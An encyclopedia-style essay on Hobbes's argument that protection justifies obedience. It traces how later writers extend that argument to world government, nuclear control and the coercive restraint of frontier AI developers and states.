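# Hobbesian arguments for coercive international authority and the morality of enforced restraint on AI developers

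## Hobbes's argument that protection justifies obedience

Hobbesian arguments for coercive authority start from the claim that people can live together securely only under a power strong enough to make them all keep the rules, and that they owe that power obedience because it protects them. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) gave the argument its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651), writing about individuals and their governments. Later writers have asked whether it extends to states, which have no ruler above them. The same reasoning now bears on whether anyone may force states and companies to hold back from building dangerous AI, and if so, who.

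Enforced restraint is any limit on AI development backed by coercion, meaning force or the threat of a penalty, whether or not the developer agrees. It would apply to frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models. Their critics worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many actors, including criminal gangs, can coerce without having legitimacy, the moral right to rule by coercion. In *Hobbes's Lesser Evil Argument for Political Authority*, Ben Jones and Manshu Tian use "political authority" to mean both legitimacy and the corresponding moral obligation of the people ruled to obey. Hobbes's interpreters disagree about how much of this he established, and even about how much he needed to establish.

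### The dispute over the new English regime

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in exile in Paris, at the end of a decade of civil war. After Parliament's army won, the victors tried and beheaded Charles I in January 1649, and soon afterwards they abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. The republic that followed depended on Oliver Cromwell's New Model Army, and many people considered it illegitimate, as Hanover College's introduction to *Leviathan* notes. Later in 1649 the government began to demand a promise of loyalty, known as the Engagement, first from officeholders and then from all adult men, who had to declare that they would be faithful to a commonwealth with no king and no House of Lords. Many of them had earlier sworn allegiance to the king, and pamphleteers argued over whether a conscientious person could make such a promise to a regime that had taken power by force. Some writers,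 including Anthony Ascham, answered that people may obey whoever actually holds power and protects them.

Hobbes joins that dispute in *A Review, and Conclusion*, at the end of his book. He complains that recent English books show how little the wars have taught people about when a subject comes to owe obedience to a conqueror. He says he wrote the whole work to show readers the "mutuall Relation between Protection and Obedience". Under this protection principle, which takes him some twenty chapters to reach, people owe obedience in return for protection, and only for as long as the protection lasts.

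### Why people without a ruler fight

Hobbes reasons from the state of nature, where people live with no common power able to enforce rules on them all. In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, he begins by arguing that people are roughly equal in strength, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even closer to equal in judgement. His joking proof is that people are seldom content with their share of something unless the shares are equal, and everyone is content with his own share of wisdom.

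Hobbes argues that people of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something only one can have, neither sees a reason to give way, and they become enemies. He says people attack one another for gain out of competition, for safety out of diffidence (his word for distrust), and for reputation out of glory, in this last case over trifles such as a smile or a different opinion.

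Distrust is the main cause of war in Hobbes's argument. Someone who would happily live within modest bounds knows that a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake and will carry it further than their safety requires. If he only defends himself while they grow stronger, he will not last long, so his safest course is to master whomever he can before they master him. His neighbours can work this out too, which gives them a reason to attack him. War can therefore follow even if nobody is wicked. By war Hobbes means a known readiness to fight, even without actual battles, much as foul weather means a run of days inclined to rain. In this condition nobody farms, trades, builds or studies much, because nobody can count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short".

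He concedes that this condition never held over the whole world at once. Part of his evidence is a secondhand picture of life in the Americas that modern readers have good reason to distrust. The rest is better: the experience of a peaceful people sliding into civil war, and the reader's own habits, since he locks his chests against his own children and servants even with laws and armed officers to protect him. (Kings, Hobbes adds in passing, face one another like gladiators, though with less misery for their subjects.)

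Hobbes's argument depends on the premise of equality more than it first appears to. A party strong enough not to fear the others, even combined, would have little Hobbesian reason to make peace with them. Hobbes partly recognizes this difficulty in chapter 15, where he remarks that even if nature had made people unequal, everyone would still have to concede equality, because those who think themselves equal will accept peace on no other terms. But this reason applies only while those people can still cause trouble.

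### Why promises need an enforcer

In the state of nature each person has what Hobbes calls the right of nature, which he defines in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, as the liberty to use his own power, as he judges best, to preserve his own life. Almost anything might help with that, so the right covers everything, including other people's bodies. Hobbes contrasts this right with "laws of nature", which are rules for staying alive that anyone can discover by reasoning. The fundamental law is to seek peace where there is hope of it and otherwise to use every advantage of war. From this he derives a second law, that a person should be willing, when others are too, to lay down his right to all things and keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. Hobbes holds that no one has to give up his right while his neighbours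 keep theirs, because he would make himself prey.

Everyone should therefore disarm together, and the obvious way to do that is by agreement. Hobbes uses "covenant" for an agreement that at least one side carries out later, on trust. If both sides are to perform later, one has to go first, and whoever goes first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy", since words are too weak to hold back ambition, avarice and anger. Between parties with no common power over them, any reasonable suspicion voids such a covenant. The suspicion must come from something that happens after the promise, because a fear that did not stop a person from promising cannot excuse him from performing. If both parties are under a power with enough force to compel them, the fear is no longer reasonable, and the one who was to go first has to do so. On this account an enforcer is useful mostly to the honest, who can now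 keep their word without ruining themselves.

Hobbes takes up a harder opponent, the Fool, in chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*. The Fool says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, identifies this line as a paraphrase of the psalm about the fool who denies God. The Fool admits that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but he asks why he should keep one when breaking it benefits him.

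Hobbes limits the question to covenants where the other side has already performed, or where some power can make the Fool perform. He gives two reasons for keeping them. First, it is unreasonable for a person to do what, as far as he can foresee, leads to his own destruction, even if luck saves him. Second, nobody survives a state of war alone. Someone who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join a confederation, or stay in one, only if its members make a mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on such mistakes to survive.

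*The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, published online in 2010, observes that the Fool argues from Hobbes's own principle of self-interest, so if he is a straw man, the straw man "has Hobbes' face". Hobbes's reply works best against a Fool who announces his policy. It is weaker against one who cheats in secret, and weaker still against one who would gain so much from a single breach that he would never need confederates again. Hobbes has the Fool raise exactly this last case, a benefit great enough to let a man disregard the power of everyone else. Using the example of seizing a crown by rebellion, Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same. This answer depends on the odds, and a developer who expected to be beyond anyone's reach once it had superintelligence would be in the Fool's position and might rate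 them differently.

In chapter 15, Hobbes also sets out less well-known rules for settling disputes. The parties should submit to an arbitrator. Nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, and nobody should judge a case if he stands to profit from one side's victory. When people make peace, no one may keep a right that he would not be content for everyone else to keep.

### What subjects authorize

Hobbes writes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Before proposing his own remedy, he rejects three others. A small alliance fails because a slight addition of strength on the other side is enough to invite an attack. A great multitude fails if each member follows his own judgement, because the members get in each other's way and a few who agree can easily subdue them. A common command that lasts for only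 one battle or war fails once the shared enemy is gone and the allies fall out. Hobbes admits that bees and ants cooperate without a ruler, but he argues that their private good coincides with the common good, while people compete for honour and many think they could govern better than their rulers.

Hobbes's remedy is for everyone to give all their power and strength to one man or one assembly. He explains this using terms he took from the theatre and set out in chapter 16. An actor speaks words that an author owns. Each person agrees with every other to be the author of whatever the chosen ruler does for the common peace and safety. It is "as if every man should say to every man" that he gives up governing himself if the other does the same. That man or assembly becomes the sovereign, with final authority to make, judge and enforce rules.

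In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, Hobbes argues that subjects covenant with one another and never with the sovereign, so the sovereign has no covenant to break and cannot forfeit power by breaking it. He reasons that if there were such a covenant, and one subject claimed that the sovereign had broken it while someone else denied it, no one would have authority to decide and they would go back to fighting. He also insists that the main powers of government belong together. A ruler who gives away the army cannot enforce the courts' judgments, and one who gives away taxation cannot pay the army. The sovereign also judges what peace requires, including which doctrines people may publish.

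Hobbes argues that the sovereign cannot do a subject an injustice, because every subject is the author of what the sovereign does and nobody can do himself an injustice. A sovereign can still commit iniquity, Hobbes's term for a wrong against God. His example is King David, who arranged the death of Uriah, a loyal subject. Hobbes concludes, in a step few readers have found easy to accept, that David wronged God but did Uriah no injustice, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased.

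The most important lines in chapter 18 for enforced restraint concern the dissenter. Hobbes says that someone who voted against the sovereign must go along with the majority. If he refuses, he remains in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice. Hobbes adds that this holds whether or not anyone asked for his consent.

### Fear, conquest and the end of obligation

Hobbes knew that hardly any government began with a meeting of free people. In *A Review, and Conclusion* he observes that there is scarcely a commonwealth in the world whose beginnings could be justified in conscience. He thinks rulers are mistaken to defend the war that brought them to power, because the next successful rebel can use the same defence. So he needs to explain how rule by conquest can be legitimate, and to answer the objection that a promise made under threat of violence does not bind.

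Hobbes answers in chapter 20 that fear does not void a promise. People who set up a sovereign by agreement act from fear of one another, just as the conquered act from fear of the conqueror. If fear made promises void, nobody in any commonwealth would owe obedience. He had already argued in chapter 14 that a man who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it, since he got his life in exchange. In chapter 21 he adds that a man who throws his goods overboard for fear that the ship will sink does so willingly, and could have refused.

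Most people will reject Hobbes's comparison with the storm because a conqueror, unlike a storm, demands something in return for relief from a danger he created. Legal systems generally refuse to enforce contracts obtained this way. Hobbes himself allows that civil law may release someone from a promise to a thief, but he thinks a defeated people's promise to a conqueror stands because no civil law exists between them.

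For Hobbes, victory alone gives the conqueror no right. A prisoner in chains owes nothing and may escape by any means he can. He becomes a subject when he accepts his life and bodily liberty in return for obedience. Anyone who lives openly under a government's protection has submitted to it, even without saying so, while someone who lives there in secret may be treated as a spy. An ordinary subject is free to submit once the enemy's guards and garrisons control his means of life, but a soldier has to wait until his own side can no longer keep an army in the field and feed him. To royalists who feared that submission would help the usurpers, Hobbes replies that those who submit support the enemy with only part of their estates, while those who refuse lose the whole to him.

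The same principle limits subjects' obligation to obey, which lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which the sovereign can protect them, because no covenant can surrender a person's natural right to protect himself when nobody else can. Subjects keep some liberties even while the sovereign can protect them. A subject may refuse an order to kill or wound himself, to go without food or medicine, or to confess to a crime without assurance of pardon. He may often decline to fight if he finds a capable substitute, though not when the defence of the country needs everyone who can bear arms. But he may never resist the sovereign in defence of somebody else, guilty or innocent. Cruelty by a sovereign who can still protect his subjects therefore releases only the people he threatens from obedience.

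By this argument, if a present government cannot protect its people from a dangerous AI system built abroad, its claim on their obedience weakens, at least where that danger is concerned. Hobbes expects people to give their obedience wherever they see protection, whether in their own sword or in another's.

### Companies as subordinate bodies

Many frontier developers are companies, which Hobbes discusses in chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*. He uses "system" for any number of people joined in one interest or one business, and calls a system regular if one man or one assembly represents the whole number. Commonwealths are the only regular systems that are absolute and independent. All the others, including trading companies, are subordinate to a sovereign power. The sovereign sets limits on what a chartered body's representatives may do, either in its charter or in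 the general law, and Hobbes reasons that a body with unlimited power would be another sovereign.

He returns to the subject in chapter 29, where he lists the diseases that kill commonwealths. They include a town large enough to raise an army from its own resources, and a great number of corporations, which he calls lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater one, like worms in a man's entrails. Both are rival centres of power inside the state. Hobbes would therefore have no difficulty with a government ordering a developer on its own territory to stop, and the developer would have no independent standing to refuse. His argument is harder to apply when the developer is a state, or when a company's sovereign would rather it raced ahead.

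### Whether protection creates a duty or only a motive

People have a reason to obey someone who can both protect and hurt them, but it is less clear that they have a duty to obey. Thomas Hughes argues in *Is Political Obligation Necessary for Obedience?* (2012) that Hobbes never established such a duty and did not need one.

Hughes starts from an exchange between the philosophers Thomas Senor and A. John Simmons. Senor argued that if citizens have no moral obligation to obey, states have no right to punish and cannot function, which he considered absurd. Simmons replied that a state may punish breaches of natural moral law, just as any third party could. Hughes thinks people disagree too much about natural law for it to justify state punishment, so he turns to *Leviathan* for an account that needs neither an obligation to obey nor a rich natural morality.

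Hughes's main evidence is Hobbes's puzzle about where the sovereign's right to punish comes from. Subjects cannot have given it to the sovereign, because nobody can give away the right to resist violence against himself. Hobbes concludes that the sovereign keeps the right everyone had in the state of nature, to use violence for self-preservation, and that the others now lend their strength to it. Hughes infers that punishment is an act of war meant to send a public message. The authority inflicts harm for a declared breach so that onlookers will be readier to obey, and with each new law the sovereign gives notice of something he will fight over. On this reading, Hobbesian law consists of practical requirements for avoiding war. Hughes considers the talk of covenants and duties a useful fiction that Hobbes kept up because he feared what people would do without it.

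Parts of the text support this. Hobbes says that the bonds of a promise draw their strength from fear of the consequences of breaking it, and he likens injustice to the absurdity of contradicting oneself. Hughes also relies on Hobbes's word "obliged", citing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who noted that a man facing a gunman is obliged to hand over his money without having an obligation to do so. In chapter 21, however, Hobbes repeatedly uses the word "Obligation", and he says that no one has any obligation that does not arise from his own act. If Hobbes meant only fear of superior force, the chained prisoner would be as obliged as anyone could be, yet Hobbes says the prisoner owes nothing until he accepts terms. Hughes can answer that such passages are part of the fiction, but the same answer could be given to any passage, which makes it hard to refute and also hard to rely on.

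If Hughes is right, a power that enforces restraint on AI developers does not need their agreement, but a developer who resists does nothing wrong either. The two are in a state of war, which the stronger side wins. Hughes accepts that this is a dangerous picture of politics and hopes that seeing it plainly will make both rulers and subjects slower to provoke each other. He also notes that government by fear has little hold on people who value something above their own survival, such as a religious cause or the life of a child.

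### Whether hypothetical consent binds

On the more familiar reading, the duty comes from consent, and Jones and Tian go through the kinds of consent Hobbes appeals to. Few people ever expressly promise to obey their government. Tacit consent, which Hobbes finds in living openly under a government's protection, can bind in some settings, as when a chairman asks for objections and hears none. But silence binds there only because the people in the room could have objected and had their objection count, and states offer no such opportunity.

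That leaves hypothetical consent. The "as if" in chapter 17 suggests that people should act as though they had agreed to a sovereign, because rational people would agree to one. Doctors rely on something similar when they treat an unconscious patient. But if the patient signed a do-not-resuscitate order beforehand, it overrides any guess about what a rational patient would want. Jones and Tian take this example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, and it seems decisive against using hypothetical consent to justify ruling people who have actually refused. A government that has publicly refused to limit its AI programme resembles the patient who signed the order. Overriding its refusal requires a justification other than hypothetical consent, such as the danger to everyone else.

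Christopher Wellman has built a theory on roughly that ground. He argues that people have a duty to rescue others from grave danger when doing so is only a small burden. The state rescues people from the perils of anarchy, and each citizen makes a small contribution to that rescue by obeying. Wellman credits Hobbes with the general picture of how perilous life without government would be. His theory fits dangerous technology well because the duty holds even if the person under it would rather accept the risk. However, Wellman originally assumed a legitimate state with just laws, and Jones and Tian doubt that actual states meet that condition, given their records of war crimes and wrongful executions.

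### Bare survival or a decent life

If people owe obedience in return for protection, it matters how much protection they get. *Leviathan* contains both a broad and a narrow answer. In chapter 17, people institute a sovereign for the sake of their preservation and "a more contented life thereby". In chapter 14, Hobbes says they want the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it". In chapter 30, he says the sovereign must procure the people's safety, which includes both bare preservation and the other contentments that people earn by lawful work.

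Hobbes's list of what releases a subject from obedience is much shorter: death, wounds, imprisonment and the loss of things a person cannot live without. For Hobbes, a sovereign who leaves the people alive but poor, ignorant and frightened has failed in his office and will answer to God for it, but the people must still obey him.

One can reconcile the two answers by reading one as about what a good ruler owes and the other as about what a subject may do about a bad one. Hobbes has a reason to allow subjects few responses. If they could withdraw obedience whenever life fell short of decent, each would have to judge for himself what decency required, and Hobbes blames that kind of private judgement for civil war. But this means that an authority could satisfy the protection principle by preventing catastrophe and doing nothing else. A body that stopped anyone from building superintelligence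 could still claim obedience on these terms, even if it impoverished or spied on half the world in the process.

### The state as the lesser evil

Jones and Tian find in *Leviathan* an argument that still holds when the argument from consent fails. Hobbes states it most clearly in chapter 20, where he grants that people may imagine many evil consequences of unlimited power but replies that the consequences of lacking it, perpetual war of everyone against his neighbour, "are much worse". In chapter 18 he compares people's passions and self-love to multiplying glasses that they have by nature, which make every small tax look like a great grievance. He says they lack the "prospective glasses" of moral and civil science that would show them the miseries in the distance.

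The lesser evil argument requires more than that benefits outweigh harms. Jones and Tian model it on discussions of defensive force and on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. Most people think that causing a harm is normally worse than allowing one, but that a person may, and sometimes must, cause a harm to prevent a far greater one. By the same reasoning, a state that commits real wrongs can still have a claim to support if the evils it prevents are far greater.

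This reading explains passages that the other readings struggle to explain. Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall, who criticize Hobbes on anthropological grounds, attribute to him the claim that everyone is at least as well off under a sovereign as outside one. Jones and Tian reply that Hobbes doesn't claim this, since Uriah was worse off, as is the one person on the side track. Hobbes speaks of the people in general, and his argument is about their chances. The reading also explains why he lets the condemned man resist the executioner, because someone who faces harm from a justified policy has no duty to submit to it quietly. Wellman has more recently moved toward a similar view. He now accepts that every state violates some rights in order to operate, and asks whether the violations are proportionate to what the state secures. Far more states fail that test than Hobbes would have conceded.

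Jones and Tian do not say that the argument succeeds. They point out that Hobbes exaggerates in the passage they rely on when he claims that no great inconvenience ever arises in a commonwealth except from its subjects' disobedience. Uriah was perfectly obedient and still came to harm. A more serious weakness is that Hobbes compares unlimited sovereignty only with universal war. He leaves out limited government because he thinks whoever can limit the sovereign must hold a greater power and so be the real sovereign. But constitutional states have divided powers for centuries without falling into a war of all against all, so showing that anarchy is terrible does not show that people must accept unlimited power to escape it.

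## The case for a world sovereign

Hobbes's argument puts people under a sovereign but leaves the sovereigns with no authority above them. Scholars call this international anarchy, a term that means only the lack of a common authority and does not imply disorder. Hobbes seems to have been content with it. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Hedley Bull (1981) finds no sign that a covenant among sovereigns ever occurred to Hobbes, and the only universal kingdom Hobbes discusses is God's.

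In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French cleric, proposed that the princes of Europe give up their right to make war and form a permanent alliance, with a congress to settle their disputes. If a ruler defied the congress, the rest would declare him a public enemy, attack him together and share the expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) presents this proposal as applying Hobbes's reasoning about individual self-preservation to princes.

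### The domestic analogy

The domestic analogy is the inference that what holds between persons without a government holds between states without a world government. Applied to Hobbes, it gives this argument:

1. People with no common power over them are in a state of war, because each has reason to fear the others and nobody can rely on a promise.
2. They can get out of it only by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to make everyone keep the peace.
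3. Reason tells anyone in a state of war to seek peace wherever there is hope of it.
4. States have no common power over them, and they resemble persons in every respect that matters to the first three premises.
5. Therefore reason tells states to seek a sovereign over them all.

Hobbes asserts the first three premises and gives some support to the fourth. Besides comparing kings to gladiators, he says in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* that a sovereign has the same right to secure his people's safety as any man has to secure his own, and that the law of nations is the same as the law of nature. Bull thinks this justifies applying everything Hobbes says about individuals in the state of nature to states.

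Hobbes gives one reason for not extending his argument to a world sovereign. He says that because kings uphold their subjects' industry even while threatening each other, their state of war does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government. In 1651, three years after the Thirty Years' War had emptied large parts of Germany, this was a generous view of how war between states affects ordinary people. If dangers between states ever became as bad for ordinary people as having no government, his reason would no longer hold. Most modern advocates of a world sovereign argue that this has happened.

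Another difficulty, raised by Bull, is that people form commonwealths partly to resist invaders, and humankind as a whole has none. A shared danger might take the invader's place, but Hobbes expected allies to fall out as soon as their common enemy was gone, so the danger would have to last, as knowledge of how to build a terrible weapon plausibly would.

### Sætra's argument from individuals

The fullest recent version of the case, Henrik Skaug Sætra's *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022), avoids the fourth premise. Sætra accepts that one could treat states as large persons and have them covenant with each other, but he prefers to start from actual persons. Hobbes builds his theory from individuals and their fear of violent death. Peace has value because it lets them escape that fear, and a state has value only so far as it brings them peace. Sætra suggests that Hobbes defended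 the state because he happened to live in a world of states. If we set that accident aside, we should judge any political arrangement by how much peace it gives individuals. Hobbes's premises then leave open whether separate states or a world government would do better.

Sætra contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), which proposes a federation of republics. Kant cared about the rights of peoples and left each state sovereign, so his federation could not coerce its members. Sætra holds that neither peoples nor states have any claim of their own to be preserved.

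This starting point also lets Sætra accuse realists of inconsistency. Realists are scholars of international relations who hold that states with no ruler above them must compete for power and security, and they usually count Hobbes among their founders. Sætra finds it paradoxical that they are so intent on ending anarchy at home while they treat anarchy abroad as inescapable. If anarchy at home is intolerable because it gets people killed, then anarchy abroad is intolerable whenever it does the same. A realist can consistently reply that he dislikes international anarchy as much as Sætra does but sees no way out of it. The dispute then becomes one about feasibility. A realist who thinks the present system is good enough cannot give this reply.

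An obvious objection is that the present world, with its trade, universities and long stretches of peace, looks nothing like Hobbes's state of nature. Sætra replies that Hobbes exaggerated. *Leviathan* mentions families and confederacies in the state of nature, and the earlier *De Cive* calls a family a little city. Sætra also draws on the historian of philosophy Kinch Hoekstra, who showed that Hobbes's famous list of what is missing there (no industry, no navigation, no arts, no letters) follows a literary convention Europeans used to describe peoples they thought uncivilized. On this reading, people in the state of nature cooperate and even make binding agreements, but cannot count on either. The modern system of states might then be a late stage of the same condition.

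This makes the analogy easier to accept, but it removes much of the case for an absolute sovereign. Hobbes relied on the misery of the state of nature to justify a sovereign without limits, and the milder that state is, the less people should be willing to give up to leave it. A state of nature that resembles the present world can still support an argument for a common authority with limited powers.

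Sætra, writing in the months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, uses the war as one of two test cases. Other governments condemned Russia, imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but none intervened directly, although he thinks they arguably had the power to. His other case is the environmental crisis. The UN's climate panel reported that year that the means of limiting the damage were technically and economically available, yet states still did far too little. A world government could act without worrying that some countries would leave the work to others.

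Climate change supports the case for a world sovereign better than the war in Ukraine does. Outside powers held back in Ukraine largely because Russia has nuclear weapons, and a world government would have faced the same difficulty unless it had already disarmed Russia. Action on climate change is held back mostly because each state gains by letting others bear the cost of cutting emissions. A body with the power to tax and fine states could change that.

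Sætra considers three doubts about whether such a government is possible or wise. Kant thought a world state would be too large to govern effectively. The transition might do more damage than the new government could later prevent. And a government built on Hobbes's theory might be neither liberal nor democratic. Sætra largely grants all three. He expects any transition to require a gradual transfer of authority to something like the United Nations, and he admits that realists are right to think this unlikely. But he argues that if a world government is necessary, difficulty alone is no reason to dismiss it, and that people should study and prepare possible routes to it and take one if it opens. This conclusion is modest, but Hobbes's law of nature would not support a stronger one, because it requires people to seek peace only where there is hope of it. Where there is no hope of a world government,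 states following Hobbes's reasoning would go back to arming themselves.

### Nuclear weapons and the power to protect

Hobbes's individuals fear one another because even the weakest can kill the strongest. For most of history a great power had little to fear from a small one, and critics have often used this difference to object to comparing states with Hobbes's individuals. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that nuclear weapons were removing the difference. A few warheads let a small state destroy a large one, and as more states acquire them, relations between states come closer to the equal vulnerability Hobbes described.

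Several people had drawn the political conclusion long before. *Order and Justice on an International Scale* (Rolf, 2013) traces it through the writings of refugees from Nazi Germany. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that humanity could have some assurance of survival only if a supranational organization with sole control of military power prevented states from making war. Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist of his day, came to agree, writing in 1960 that no state could protect its citizens against an all-out atomic attack. He argued that governments should therefore hand their nuclear weapons to a common agency, making themselves unnecessary as guardians of their frontiers.

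John Herz, another of the refugees, supplied the history behind this idea in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He argued that people eventually recognize whatever authority has the power to protect them. Gunpowder had made walled towns and castles useless, and the territorial state replaced them because it could surround a whole country with a "hard shell" of fortresses and armies. Blockade, propaganda and aerial bombing had each pierced that shell, and nuclear weapons made it pointless. He took some of this back in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), when the nation-state was plainly lasting longer than he had predicted.

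Gregory Kavka named this line of thought the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). But he considered world government unrealistic and put his long-term hopes in mutual disarmament.

The argument seems to follow directly from the protection principle, which holds that people owe a state obedience only while it can protect them. No state can protect its people from nuclear attack, so no state has a claim to final authority any longer, and that claim should pass to a body that can protect everyone.

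This argument, as it stands, proves too much. If vulnerability to a missile released people from obedience, nobody in a country within range of one would now have any duty to obey the law. Hobbes allows a subject to submit to a new ruler only after protection has actually failed. He never required a sovereign to make people invulnerable, and no sovereign could, since people can be murdered even in a well-run commonwealth. A state that cannot stop a missile still protects its people from burglars and ordinary armies, so they get something for their obedience.

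The last step is weaker still. Under the protection principle, people owe obedience to whoever actually protects them. No world government exists to protect anyone, so nobody owes one obedience yet. If states lost their claim to obedience, the right to judge would return to each individual, which is the outcome Hobbes feared most. The argument still supports a more limited conclusion. If a state cannot protect its people from some danger, it has no good Hobbesian ground for refusing to share authority over that danger with a body that could, because protecting them is the state's purpose.

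Even this argument depends on states being unable to protect their citizens, which many writers denied. A person killed in his sleep cannot retaliate, but a state with hidden or well-defended missiles can, and an enemy who knows this has good reason not to attack. Rolf quotes the philosopher Marshall Cohen, who thought that states' power to destroy each other's populations strengthened the analogy between states and individuals, but that their power to retaliate undermined it. Bull went further and argued that nuclear weapons had made international anarchy more tolerable. As the years passed without a nuclear war, many supporters of world government came to accept deterrence.

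Deterrence does not protect against people who want to die and have no territory to lose. Rolf describes how the attacks of September 2001 revived the old fear in this form. Deterrence also has to work every time. If the chance of a breakdown were only 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, but the historian Campbell Craig, whom Rolf also quotes, thinks it utopian to predict that deterrence will succeed forever. Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that supporters of a world government do not expect it to solve global problems easily, and claim only that nothing else can solve them. A fair comparison would also have to include the yearly chance that a world government breaks down into civil war, which is unknown too.

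### The Baruch Plan and Russell's threat

Governments came closest to testing the argument in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. In March a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, published a plan drafted by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought inspectors could never keep up with rival national programmes, so it proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving states only the harmless work. If a government seized a plant, everyone else would know at once what it intended.

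President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. When Baruch addressed the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, he kept the authority and added swift and certain punishment, which the panel had left out, for any state that broke the rules. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking its promises about atomic weapons. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working.

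Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, then discuss control, and the veto would stay. The Soviet government expected to lose most votes in any UN body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it came to condemn Western schemes for world government as attempts to impose "American monopolistic capitalism" on the world. Stalin's own bomb program was also well advanced. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

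Hobbes would have recognized the deadlock, because each side asked the other to go first, and whichever did so would have been at the other's mercy. Like Hobbes, Baruch saw that a covenant needs force behind it. But the authority he proposed had no forces of its own, and abolishing the veto could not give it any. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a war fought by the United States and its allies, with or without a vote. For this reason, Acheson had objected that threatening sure punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly make the Russians refuse it.

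The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took this logic further. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he urged the United States and its friends to form an international government with control of all serious weapons and to invite the Soviet Union to join. If it declined, they should put pressure on it, even at the risk of war. Russell thought the Soviets would almost certainly give in, and that otherwise war would come anyway, later, when both sides had atomic bombs. His biographers still dispute whether he ever recommended starting a war. He denied it for some years, then largely conceded in a 1959 BBC interview that he had been prepared to see the threat carried out. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, he campaigned for nuclear disarmament instead, but he still believed that only a world government with a monopoly on the worst weapons could make peace secure.

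Russell's proposal fits awkwardly with the domestic analogy. According to the analogy, states need a sovereign because they are equally vulnerable, but his plan for creating one depended on a single state being far less vulnerable than the rest for a few years. That state would have the least Hobbesian reason to want a sovereign over itself, and would more naturally become the sovereign.

### From the bomb to other technologies

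Nuclear weapons are hard to make, which is why only a few governments have them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if they were easy to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

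Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states have only a limited capacity to prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and the world has only a limited capacity to solve global coordination problems. Human motives also vary enough that at least a few people would use a means of mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Leaving this condition would take much more effective preventive policing, much stronger global governance, or both, depending on the technology. Bostrom gives this as one reason for such powers, to be weighed against their dangers.

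In one respect, Bostrom restores Hobbes's premise more completely than the atomic scientists did. If one person could destroy a city with kitchen equipment, the weakest could kill the strongest, and millions of them at once. An authority over states would then not be enough. Someone would have to watch individuals everywhere, and Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device that records what they do. Such an authority would reach much further into private life than anything Baruch had in mind.

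The political scientist Nathan Sears proposes that states pursue "existential security", a policy of protecting the survival of humankind, as national security protects the survival of one state. His case rests on what he calls survival interdependence. When a war, an engineered disease or an AI system could end civilization, no government can secure its own people's survival alone, and trying to do so by getting ahead of its rivals may make everyone less safe. Hobbes offered the consolation in 1651 that sovereigns could shelter their subjects' industry from the dangers that sovereigns create, but under survival interdependence they no longer can. This shows that states need each other's restraint, but the claim that they need a common ruler to get it would need a separate argument.

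Mark Coeckelbergh's *The case for global governance of AI* (*AI & Society*, 2024) sets out a Hobbesian argument for governing AI globally. On this argument, nations with no authority above them race to develop AI and neglect safety and ethics, which leads to injustice, concentrated power and perhaps totalitarianism. A global authority could prevent this by restraining them. Coeckelbergh cites Sætra for the parallel with climate change. He doesn't rest his own case on Hobbes, and he notes that the European Union, the United States and China had all begun to regulate AI, so the race might be less ruinous than the Hobbesian argument implies. His main argument is moral. National rules protect only the people lucky enough to live under them, and justice requires protecting everyone else too, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

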